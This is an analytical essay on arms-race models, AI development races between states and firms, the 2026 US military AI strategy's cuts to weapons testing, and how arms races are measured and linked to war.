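$$\frac{dy}{dt} = lx - by + h$$

The left side of each equation is the speed at which a country's arms grow. For the first country, the right side has these terms:

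- $ky$ is the reaction to the rival. The more arms the rival has, the faster this country arms, and k is the strength of the reaction.
- $-ax$ is what Richardson called fatigue. Arms are expensive, so a large stock slows further growth.
- $g$ is grievance, a constant push to arm that would remain even if the rival had no arms at all. It is negative for a contented country.

The second country has its own reaction l, fatigue b and grievance h. If fatigue outweighs reaction (ab > kl), both countries' arms settle at a stable level. If reaction outweighs fatigue (kl > ab) and both countries have grievances, their arms grow without limit.

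Suppose the two countries are identical, with a = b = 0.2 and g = h = 1, and both start with no arms. The stable level, if there is one, is then g/(a − k):

| Reaction (k = l) | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.3 | 9.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.19 | 9.5 | 39 | 63 | 100 |
| 0.21 | 10.5 | 65 | 172 | no limit |

A reaction of 0.19 leads to a stable balance and a reaction of 0.21 to a runaway race, but after ten years the two differ by only a tenth, which is too little for an analyst to detect from ordinary intelligence estimates.

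The equations also show why a project's effect is hard to judge from inside the project. Suppose the first country starts a programme that raises its g from 1 to 1.1. If k and l are 0.1, the two countries' combined arms eventually rise by 1 unit, and the rival contributes about a third of that. If k and l are 0.19, the same programme adds 10 units, and the rival contributes nearly half. An assessor therefore could not predict which increase to expect from a description of the programme alone, however complete.

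Countries can race without grievances. If both have a defensiveness of 0.21 (k = l = 0.21) and both are contented (g = h = −1), their arms shrink from any starting level below 100 but grow without limit from any level above it. According to the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, Richardson thought that people often mistake defensiveness (k and l) for aggressive intent (g and h).

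Richardson tested the equations on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. He assumed that the two alliances reacted equally strongly, plotted the yearly increase against the total, and found the points lay close to a straight line. The slope gave k − a ≈ 0.73 per year, well inside the runaway range. He called the fit "marvelously good", but it rests on only four points.

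Smith notes that military budgets can also grow exponentially because of pressures inside each country, such as an arms industry, or because both countries are responding to a third. He finds only limited evidence for stable equations of this kind in later data. India and Pakistan seemed to fit from 1962 to 1997, but the relationship appears to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers.

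Whether arms levels settle also depends on what officials react to. Richardson considered countries that react to the gap between the rival's arms and their own, instead of to the rival's total. In that version, arms levels always settle, however strong the reaction, and in the symmetric example they settle at 5. An assessor would therefore need to know whether a rival's planners react to the gap or the total, as well as what they buy.

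### Cutting safety to win

Richardson said his equations described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) assume that competitors do think, and find that the outcome can still be terrible. They modelled teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but think the model also fits other technology races in which the winner gains a great deal.

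Each team starts with a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is low, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

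Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing only its own. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Race | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Same, but e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Same as the first row, but μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
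| Same as the first row, but five teams | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The danger falls when enmity is lower and rises when there are more teams or when capability matters less. Surprisingly, it also rises from left to right in the first row, as the teams learn more.

With no information, each of the two teams has an even chance of winning. If one cuts its safety by 1 percentage point, its chance of winning rises by half a point. But it also adds a point of risk in the half of cases it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss cancel out, so neither team has a reason to give up total safety.

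A team that knows it is weak takes more risk than one that knows it is strong. It will win only if its rival is weaker still, so its risk-taking will seldom have consequences, and any extra chance of winning is valuable. In the first-row race, a team with a capability of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.25, while a team with a capability of 2 chooses total safety.

When both teams know both capabilities, the danger comes from close races. A leader that is ahead by 0.1 has to cut its safety to 0.1, because otherwise the follower could gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. The chance of disaster is then 90%. A leader that is ahead by 1 or more can maintain total safety without being overtaken, but in the race in the first row, the gap is less than 1 three times out of four.

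There are exceptions. If e and μ are both 0.5, the risk is lower when two teams know everything (67%) than when each knows only its own capability (78%). If μ is 10, e is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to gamble.

This model does not show that defence ministries should keep everything secret. Its teams choose once and never meet again, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, they cannot watch a rival or coordinate with it over time. Two states that can see each other's tests might race harder, but each could also check whether the other is keeping a promise.

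### Luck, secrecy and the loser's mistakes

In the 2013 model, the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. If a state's score is ahead by d, its chance of winning is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-m d)}$$

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is about 52% when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 99% when m is 50. At low decisiveness, cutting safety buys so little that states hardly bother. More decisive races are usually more dangerous.

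This changes the result about information. In an example with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6, and safer below that. The warning in *Racing to the Precipice* therefore applies mainly to bitter rivals in a race that a small lead would settle. Military AI may not be such a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness when a technology builds on an existing one, as each new version of a targeting model may do, because effort then brings predictable gains. But if both sides replace their models every few months, it is unclear what winning would mean.

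One of the historical cases used to illustrate the model is the Cold War missile build-up. In 1957 Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles faster instead of giving up. When American officials learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case is good evidence that governments hurry when they overestimate a rival. It is weak evidence about safety, because it shows a build-up, which Richardson's equations would also cover, rather than a loss of precautions.

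The Manhattan Project is a better illustration. Early in the Second World War, when nobody knew whether a bomb was feasible, physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 success looked much more likely, and the American effort sped up. Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere and urged delay. His colleagues showed this was improbable, but some remained worried until after the first test. Germany turned out to be far from building a bomb, and Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known.

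Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer of them and the danger rises. This version probably fits military AI best, because a state that is behind still fields drones that can fire on the wrong ship.

Other models vary who is racing. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is behind holds back a risky technology until it catches up, if the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and the risk rises. When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they race for a prize they expect to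 leave them worse off.

### People in a simulated race

All of these results follow from assumptions about rational players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave. The experiment paired 338 online participants, who played companies developing a technology. In each round, a participant could choose Safe and move one step, or choose Unsafe, move 1.5 steps and earn more. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever got furthest won a prize. But each Unsafe choice raised the winner's chance of losing everything, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

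The experimenters had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people with a taste for risk would choose Unsafe more often. The data supported neither prediction. In an exploratory analysis, they found that participants copied each other. When the race was level and participants had chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if their rival had just chosen Unsafe.

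The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. In one of the two fullest statistical models, people who were further behind chose Unsafe significantly more often (p = 0.048), but in the other the effect was not significant (p = 0.113). The risk also fell only on the person who took it, whereas a military AI accident can hurt both sides and many bystanders. The experiment gives some support to the idea that carelessness spreads between rivals, but an assessor can't use it to estimate how strongly a defence ministry would react.

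### The American strategy of January 2026

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, issued a new AI strategy for the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). Staff are to treat the danger of moving too slowly as greater than "the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define imperfect alignment or estimate either risk. An impact assessment is supposed to weigh these two risks for each system, but Hegseth has ranked them the same way for every system.

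Hegseth's instructions list test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting and hiring. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that is not in statute. Suppliers must make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, and the department is to use this as a primary criterion in choosing them. The lead projects report their deployment speed every month. The department's points-based risk guide is voluntary, so a programme can skip it without a waiver.

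Thirty days may be long enough for a test. If a tester needs 10,000 images to learn how often analysts overrule a very accurate AI, and each image takes 45 seconds, a few analysts could finish the 125 hours of work in a week. But the month also has to cover security checks, integration and training, and the process starts again with the next model. The strategy asks for continuous experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days, which could reveal faults quickly if operators can recognise them.

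A few days later, Hegseth praised Elon Musk's method in a speech at a SpaceX site: "question every requirement, delete the dumb ones, and accelerate like hell". The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* quotes the speech and warns that states competing to be first will neglect safety.

### Fewer testers

The Pentagon had already cut the office that oversees realistic testing of its weapons. Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals over weapons that entered service with serious faults. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) ordered the office cut to 30 civilian and 15 military posts. Hegseth argued that redundant functions were slowing the deployment of the best systems, and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

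*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff took on programmes outside their expertise. They told GAO that forces were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. These staff have an interest in saying so, but they also know which tests no one is monitoring.

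GAO counted 89 authorised civilian posts at the Pentagon's testing office in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Other sources differ on the starting figure. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reported 82 civilian staff, and a letter from lawmakers published by Senator Warren's office (2026) gives 126 posts. The office also cut its list of programmes under oversight from 265 to 173, for several reasons. On GAO's figures, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about 3.0 before the staff cut to 3.8 in January 2026. That is an increase of less than a third, partly because the list was shorter.

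The lawmakers add that by February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on a faster acquisition route. They also say that its unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. An outside assessor would have relied on those reports.

The order covers weapons of every kind and mentions neither AI nor a rival. Its stated aims are efficiency and faster deployment, which a government might pursue without any competitor, so an AI race may not be the full explanation. Whatever the motive, there are fewer independent testers to notice when an AI programme takes shortcuts.

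### How the accepted level of risk moves

Race pressure can also change how much risk people consider acceptable. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations use talk of an arms race with China to justify lower safety thresholds. A risk threshold is the level above which somebody must act to reduce a risk. They want elected representatives and regulators to set this threshold after public debate, using estimates from technical experts.

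Khlaaf and Myers West's main comparison is with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. During the Cold War, Starr recommended that the risk from nuclear power never exceed about 100 deaths a year per million people, which is comparable to the risks people accept in ordinary life. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that a country can compete with a dangerous rival and still keep firm limits.

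The comparison is useful but imperfect, because Starr's limit applied to power stations and the race was in weapons. The argument also lacks measurements of a threshold before and after the AI race began, and most military AI had no agreed threshold to lower. It is most convincing as a description of a gap, since the people in the greatest hurry can set the limit themselves where nobody else has.

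This could easily happen under the Pentagon's risk guide, which lets decision makers choose their own limits. If they raised the limit for a single risk from 6 to 9, a system with a risk that scores 8 would pass unchanged.

Shorter testing can be even harder to see in an assessment. Suppose a drone completes 300 trials without a serious failure. At the 95% confidence level, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1%. After only 30 clean trials, it could be nearly 10%. But an assessor who records a best guess of "very unlikely" will enter the same score in both cases. The hurried project will look no riskier unless the method rates risk higher when evidence is weak, as the scheme by Blanchard and colleagues does.

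### The case for moving fast

The most serious counterargument is that caution can be dangerous too. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, believes the department has historically used too little AI. If a rival fields better systems first, soldiers may die for lack of them, and the rival may become bolder.

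An example with invented numbers shows how strong this argument can be. A careful state has a 5% risk of disaster if it wins the race, and a hurried one 15%. If both move at the same pace, each wins half the time, and if only one hurries, it wins 70% of the time. With an enmity of 0.5, the values to the first state on the scale of *Racing to the Precipice* are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
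|---|---|---|
| First state is careful | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| First state hurries | 0.74 | 0.64 |

The first state does better by hurrying, whatever the rival does. Its worst outcome of the four is to be careful while the rival hurries, because it probably loses the race and still faces the risk from the rival's hurried system. A minister who believed these numbers would be right to reject a unilateral slowdown.

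But the rival has the same table, so both hurry and get 0.64 each, although they would get 0.71 each if both were careful. To reach that, they would need some kind of commitment to each other, which a project team can't make. The conclusion also depends on enmity. If enmity is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the first state does better by being careful in both columns. The claim that "falling behind is the greater danger" therefore depends on quantities that could differ between systems, so it may not hold for all of them.

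A different objection is that good testing speeds up adoption. According to the lawmakers' letter, GAO said in December 2025 that involving testers early is one of the practices essential to delivering weapons when users need them. A fault found during design may take a week to fix, but the same fault in a fielded system may ground the fleet. In *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, Black (2026) similarly counts effective governance and regulation among the things that make a military competitive.

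If this is right, the models are flawed, because they assume that any added safety lowers a team's score. The first months of testing might raise the score, and only later months lower it. This seems plausible, though GAO's advice comes from its study of good practice, not from a trial comparing fast and slow programmes. An early gain from testing would also give a ministry in a race a selfish reason to keep its testers.

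Militaries also have little use for weapons that don't work. A commander will not want a drone that might attack friendly troops, so buyers are likely to punish careless suppliers even without an ethics form. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) agree that poorly validated AI weapons are likely to underperform in combat. Khlaaf and Myers West go further, arguing that lower safety standards could leave the United States weaker against China.

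Buyers do exert this pressure, but only over faults they notice and care about. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that AI can fail abruptly in surroundings unlike those of its tests, so a weapon may look reliable until it is used in a war somewhere new. They also suspect that policymakers overestimate AI weapons because they fear investing too little. Some failures do the buyer little harm. A tool that finds enemy vehicles quickly but sometimes mistakes a farmer's truck for one could be popular with its users for years.

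### What an assessor could use

Richardson's equations and the safety-cutting models suit different levels of a ministry. An office that sees the whole portfolio could use Richardson's equations to compare scenarios. It could assume a weak and a strong reaction from the rival and report both results, such as the 1 unit and 10 units in the example above. This would stop anyone from treating the rival's arms as fixed, though it would not be a forecast.

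For a single project, *Racing to the Precipice* is more useful, because the team knows some of the inputs to its model. The team can list the tests it skipped, the requirements somebody waived and the weeks it gained, and say why it needed those weeks. A deadline set by an actual deployment is a better reason for these shortcuts than a general claim that the country is in a race.

Other inputs are missing, and better paperwork won't supply them:

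- **Reaction.** Nobody can say how much a rival will build or hurry because of one particular system.
- **The price of speed.** Nobody knows how much risk a month of testing removes from a new kind of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), a model of two countries racing towards superintelligence, simply assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe.
- **Decisiveness.** Emery-Xu and colleagues concede that it is difficult to quantify, and suggest judging it from how confident officials sound about rapid progress.
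- **Enmity.** This is a political judgement about how bad a rival's success would be, and engineers have no special insight into it.

An assessor can still work backwards from a decision to the level of enmity it implies. In the two-state example, hurrying is worthwhile against a careful rival only if enmity is above about 0.37, and against a rival that is already hurrying only if it is above about 0.18. Officials who approve the hurried version against a careful rival are therefore treating that rival's success as at least about 37% as bad as a disaster. They may well believe that, and the minister who signs the assessment can then say whether they are right.

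## How an arms race is detected and measured

Richardson's equations assume that two countries react to each other's arms. To find out whether real countries do, political scientists look for a rivalry, unusually fast growth in arms on both sides, and evidence that each side is arming in response to the other. Published budgets show growth fairly well, but reaction is much harder to show because it depends on motives.

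Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou, who study Greece and Turkey, call fast military growth on both sides a "mutual military buildup". They call it an arms race only if competition between the two states drives it. Neighbours may also arm at the same time because each fears a third country, or because a new technology has made everyone's equipment obsolete.

### The rules for counting a race

Under a strict definition proposed by the political scientist Michael Wallace in 1979, two states are in an arms race only if they are roughly comparable in strength and both raise military spending abnormally fast because of their rivalry, not domestic pressures. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%. Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, sets out this definition in *Debunking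 the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021).

Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, used a lower threshold and looked only at states whose leaders saw each other as rivals. Their list has 71 races, which peacesciencer's *Conventional Arms Races During Periods of Rivalry* makes available as a data table. The documentation for a newer dataset, *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War*, summarises their rule:

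- The two states are rivals.
- Each increases its military spending or its personnel by at least 8% over the previous year.
- This continues for at least three years.
- Historical evidence suggests that the build-ups are aimed at each other.

The last condition requires judgement, and so do the others in practice. The newer dataset leaves out a "race" between China and Japan from 1940 to 1944 because the two were already at war. It also drops one between Ethiopia and Somalia in the 1970s because Somalia's figures show only one year of mobilisation. A state that increases its military spending by 7% a year nearly doubles it in ten years without ever meeting the threshold.

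### Do arms races lead to war?

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each, he multiplied the two sides' smoothed growth rates in arms spending and counted a high product as an arms race. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after a race, and only 3 of the other 71. He concluded that arms races are at least an important early warning.

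Critics found two faults, which James Morrow summarised in a 1989 article excerpted in *Literature Review* (2011). One was that Wallace's index multiplies the two sides' growth rates, so it can give the same score whether both sides are arming unusually fast or only one is. Growth of 10% on both sides gives a product of 100, but so does 25% on one side and 4% on the other, and 4% is normal by Wallace's own standard.

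Wallace also erred by splitting disputes among many states into pairs. Suppose ten disputes follow arms races and four become wars, a rate of 40%. If one of those wars has two states fighting three, it splits into six pairs, and the same events now count as 9 wars in 15 disputes, or 60%. The world wars had many participants, so they had a large effect on Wallace's result.

Diehl (1983), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, counted each dispute as a single case and required both sides to grow quickly. Under those rules, only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up became wars. Mike Horn made similar corrections in 1984 but got higher rates, which depended on whether he measured growth over six years or twelve. Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, reran the analysis with several measures of an arms race and several lists of disputes, and found a significant link to war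 every time. The last row of the table comes from the newer dataset and counts a confrontation as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people.

| Study | Wars after a race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
| Horn, six-year races | at most 9 of 15 (60%) | |
| Horn, twelve-year races | at most 6 of 13 (46%) | |
| Sample, using Diehl's measure | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
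| *Mutual Military Build-Ups and War* | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Diehl and Sample found almost the same rate of war after an arms race, although Diehl saw no relationship between the two and Sample saw a strong one. The main difference is the number of cases. Diehl had only 12 disputes after a race, so his 25% is compatible with a true rate from about 5% to 57% and was not good evidence that races are harmless. Wallace's 82% was not reproduced after the recoding either. The larger datasets suggest that a dispute after a build-up becomes a war about one time in four or five, roughly three times as often as other disputes.

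The time limit for counting a war as the result of a dispute also matters. Sample found that many disputes Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending without war were between states that fought each other within five years.

### Deterrence and rivalry

All of these counts cover only disputes, so they leave out any race that frightened both sides into avoiding a dispute. Including those races could reverse the conclusion. In an invented example, 100 pairs of states race, 20 of them have a dispute and 5 of those go to war. Another 100 pairs don't race, 60 of them have a dispute and 6 of those go to war. Racing looks dangerous when wars are counted per dispute (25% against 10%), but slightly safer than not racing when they are counted per pair (5% against 6%).

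Gibler and colleagues identified arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993 without looking at whether the rivals had disputes. They found that races made both disputes and wars more likely, which is the best evidence against the idea that arms races deter conflict.

Rivalry could still be a common cause. States that hate each other may both arm faster and fight more often, even if arming adds nothing to the danger. In another invented example, bitter rivals go to war in 30% of their disputes and mild rivals in 10%, whether or not they race:

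| | After a race | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Bitter rivals | 18 wars in 60 disputes | 12 in 40 |
| Mild rivals | 1 in 10 | 9 in 90 |
| All | 19 in 70 (27%) | 21 in 130 (16%) |

Arms races look much more dangerous in the bottom row only because bitter rivals race more. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, therefore asked for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Comparing rivals only with other rivals removes just part of the problem, because some rivals are far more hostile than others.

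According to Nioutsikos and colleagues, later research gives arms races a secondary but important role within rivalries. Sample found that arms races had an effect separate from rivalry, but only before 1946. This seriously limits how far the findings can be applied to military AI. Nuclear weapons are an obvious possible reason for the change, and the United States and China both have them.

Spending data can also miss a race. Greece and the Ottoman Empire, which fought several wars, competed to buy modern battleships from 1912 to 1914. The Ottoman government ordered two and Greece placed its own orders. The Ottoman ships were due first, so Greek leaders considered attacking before they arrived. Then the First World War began, and Britain seized the Ottoman ships. Yet some quantitative studies find no build-up at any point in the two countries' history, while others find one between Greece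 and Turkey from 1975 to 1978. A race over military AI could easily resemble the one over battleships, since a few systems might matter more than the total budget.

### Today's budgets under the old rules

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, SIPRI (2026), estimates military spending after inflation for most countries:

| Country | 2025 spending | Change from 2024 | Change since 2016 |
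|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | +11% |
| China (estimate) | $336 billion | +7.4% | +62% |
| United Kingdom | $89 billion | −2.0% | +32% |
| India | $92 billion | +8.9% | +39% |
| Pakistan | $12 billion | +11% | +19% |

The United States and China are not in an arms race on these figures. American spending fell, and China's largest rise in a decade was 7.4%, below the 8% threshold. India and Pakistan both exceeded 8% in 2025, but they would need to do so for three years to qualify as an arms race.

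Both parts of the verdict on the United States and China are uncertain. SIPRI counts military aid as spending by the donor, and American spending fell mainly because aid to other countries dropped sharply. China's figure is an estimate, and an error of less than one percentage point would put its growth in 2025 above the threshold. Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Arms*, warn more generally that missing values and measurement error in military spending data threaten existing findings.

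A larger problem is that SIPRI's totals have no separate line for AI. Suppose that AI is 1% of a defence budget and grows by 50% a year while everything else stays flat. After five years, AI spending has grown more than sevenfold, but the whole budget has never grown by more than 2.5% in a year, so a rule based on total spending would not detect the increase.

### What counts as spending on AI?

In the American budget request for fiscal year 2027, which the Pentagon presented in April 2026, the amount for autonomy and drones varies with the category used. DefenseScoop (2026) reported a request of $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics, or 3.6% of the $1.5 trillion total. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gave $75 billion (5%) for drones and defences against them. The Department of War's *DoW FY2027 Mandatory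 Funding Overview* lists $102.5 billion (6.8%) for "Next Generation Technology and Autonomy". None of these is a figure for AI, because they include items such as airframes and supplies, and software such as Maven may be budgeted under other headings.

The growth rate also depends on which budget is measured. The budget of the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small office that tests drones with American commandos, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. But ExecutiveGov reports that total funding for drones and counter-drone technology would only triple. The larger multiple mostly reflects a reorganisation of the budget, so it is poor evidence of an arms race.

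The money was also only a request. Most of the group's funding depends on reconciliation, a special procedure for passing budget laws through Congress (Breaking Defense, 2026). In October, Hegseth was still asking for $50 billion by this route (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that if reconciliation failed, the department might give up some traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). In that case, spending on autonomy could grow quickly without any growth in total spending.

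Cole and Wilkinson put spending by Britain, a smaller power, at over $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, this would be about $1.3 billion a year, or 1.5% of British military spending in 2025. The figure covers autonomous systems, not AI in general, so it isn't comparable with any of the American figures. Analysts have to piece together an estimate for China from sources such as procurement notices.

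### Indicators other than budgets

Contracts show what a ministry has agreed to buy, and when. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed an agreement with seven AI companies to put their systems on classified networks, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition*. But a cloud computing contract may serve both the payroll office and a targeting cell. Much of the investment is also private. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment...* (Bego, 2026) puts private investment in defence at more than $48 billion in 2025. American technology giants spent over $300 billion that year on data centres and other infrastructure, mostly to compete in commercial AI, though militaries can use the results. To avoid exaggerating or missing an arms race, a measure has to count some of this spending as military, but not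 all of it.

Fielded systems are closer to what a rival fears than spending is, but they can lag far behind it. Replicator, the drone programme that the autonomous warfare group replaces, struggled to meet its fielding targets, according to DroneXL (2026). Maven, whose users doubled within 2026, is the clearest American example of rapid fielding. Outsiders can observe Chinese hardware too, and SIPRI notes that China tested prototypes of two new combat aircraft in 2025, but they can't see what software the aircraft carry. Scharre says in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that states can count each other's ships and tanks, but may have no way to compare two algorithms for controlling a swarm of drones except by fighting.

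Patent totals for the United States, China or Britain would be a poor measure of a current arms race. They count inventions, whether or not a military uses them. A patent on recognising vehicles in images could belong to a carmaker, and governments can keep patents with military value secret. Applications are also usually published about 18 months after filing, by which time a ministry may have replaced its models several times.

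Doctrine and official statements are the best public evidence of motive. The Senate Appropriations Committee says in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that its recommendation reflects the threat from "increasingly aligned adversaries", and it names China first. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, and American writers use "hyperwar" for a similar idea. Britain says it wants AI to preserve its military edge. These statements show that officials and scholars are thinking about rivals, but naming a rival also helps to secure funding.

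Testing time is the only one of these indicators that measures haste directly. The United States publishes some evidence, such as GAO's counts of staff at the Pentagon's testing office. China publishes nothing comparable, and Britain's summary of its AI assurance doesn't give testing times. Developers may also skip tests for reasons other than competition with a rival. The developers of the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed the skipped tests on a funding deadline.

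### An arms race or a competition in adoption?

Scharre accepts that the United States and China are comparable rivals whose policies depend on each other. But in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* he argues that they are not in an AI arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and military spending on it is too small. He cites an estimate of $5 billion for American military AI research in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In the October 2025 interview he put the share at roughly 1% and called the contest an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to the military that learns to use AI best.

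He doesn't think this makes it safe. He thinks merely believing in a race could lead militaries to field AI before testing it properly.

The 1% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it measures a share at one point in time. The definitions of a race that Scharre relies on concern growth, and a small share can grow very quickly. The figure also predates the 2027 request. If Congress provides most of the money requested for autonomy, it will be hard to keep arguing that the sums are trivial, even though only part of the money is for AI.

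Official talk of a "race" can't settle whether the term fits, because Wallace's definition excludes growth that comes from domestic politics. People who prefer the term can cite Hegseth's use of it in his January strategy, and Lawfare gives further examples, including Senator Ted Cruz's call to "outrace" China in innovation. But Cruz was talking about commercial AI and arguing against heavy regulation at home.

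On the public evidence, "adoption competition" is a safer description than "arms race" for now. Calling it an arms race would require evidence of several years of fast growth in military AI on both sides, but the figures show only one large American funding request and no comparable Chinese series. The think tank CEPA warns that there are so many statistics about an AI race that a careful selection can support almost any story, so an assessor should choose the indicators before seeing the latest numbers.

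### What an assessor could track

A ministry could follow a few indicators each year for itself and its main rivals:

- growth in the same, narrowly defined budget category over at least three years, using money spent and not money requested
- systems delivered and in use, compared with the number planned
- the time from a model's release to its military use, and the share of planned tests that took place
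- official documents that name a rival's particular system as the reason for a purchase
- spending by similar states that do not face that rival, to show how much growth would probably have happened anyway

The ministry should also watch purchases outside AI, because an AI budget would not show any increase in missile purchases caused by targeting software. In the Australian Institute's article, Nimra Javed argues that software that finds more targets will push states to stockpile more missiles. After the war with Iran, the US Navy asked for a 1,200% increase in Tomahawk production, though Javed concedes that there is no evidence that targeting software caused this.

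None of these indicators can isolate the contribution of one system, because a rival responds to everything it sees at once. If Chinese spending on military AI jumped in 2027, the increase would follow Maven's expansion, but also the war with Iran, the $1.5 trillion budget request, a series of new commercial models and whatever China had already planned. To work out Maven's share, an assessor would have to know what China would have spent if everything else had happened and Maven had not expanded, which even a complete set of Chinese accounts would not show.

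## How a lower cost of fighting changes the choice of war

A state's readiness to use its weapons depends partly on the cost of conflict, so even a complete record of what it buys would not show how ready it is to use them. In the standard model of why states fight, whether a lower cost leads to more wars depends on whose cost falls and on how much each side knows about the other.

### Four kinds of cost

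*Deterrence in the Drone Age* (Zegart, 2014) divides the cost of military action into blood, treasure and political will, all of which fall on the state that acts. Harm to the other side is a fourth cost, and AI and uncrewed systems don't affect all four in the same way.

The clearest reduction in the cost of fighting is in a state's own casualties. Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, count 568 American drone strikes between 2002 and 2015 with no pilot casualties. But they stress that the cost of a war depends largely on the harm the opponent inflicts, and an opponent with missiles can still inflict it. Drones reduce the risk of sending a force abroad, but not the harm from being bombed at home. Targeting software such as Maven has less effect on casualties because it mostly saves staff time.

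A defence ministry can spend more on its forces overall and still make each war cheaper to start. At the prices Zegart gave in 2014, a Reaper drone cost about $12 million, an F-22 fighter cost ten times as much, and one American service member in Afghanistan cost $2.1 million a year. A whole fleet of drones can still be very expensive, as the Pentagon's latest budget request shows, but a cabinet deciding whether to fight has already paid for the fleet and should count only the extra cost of using it.

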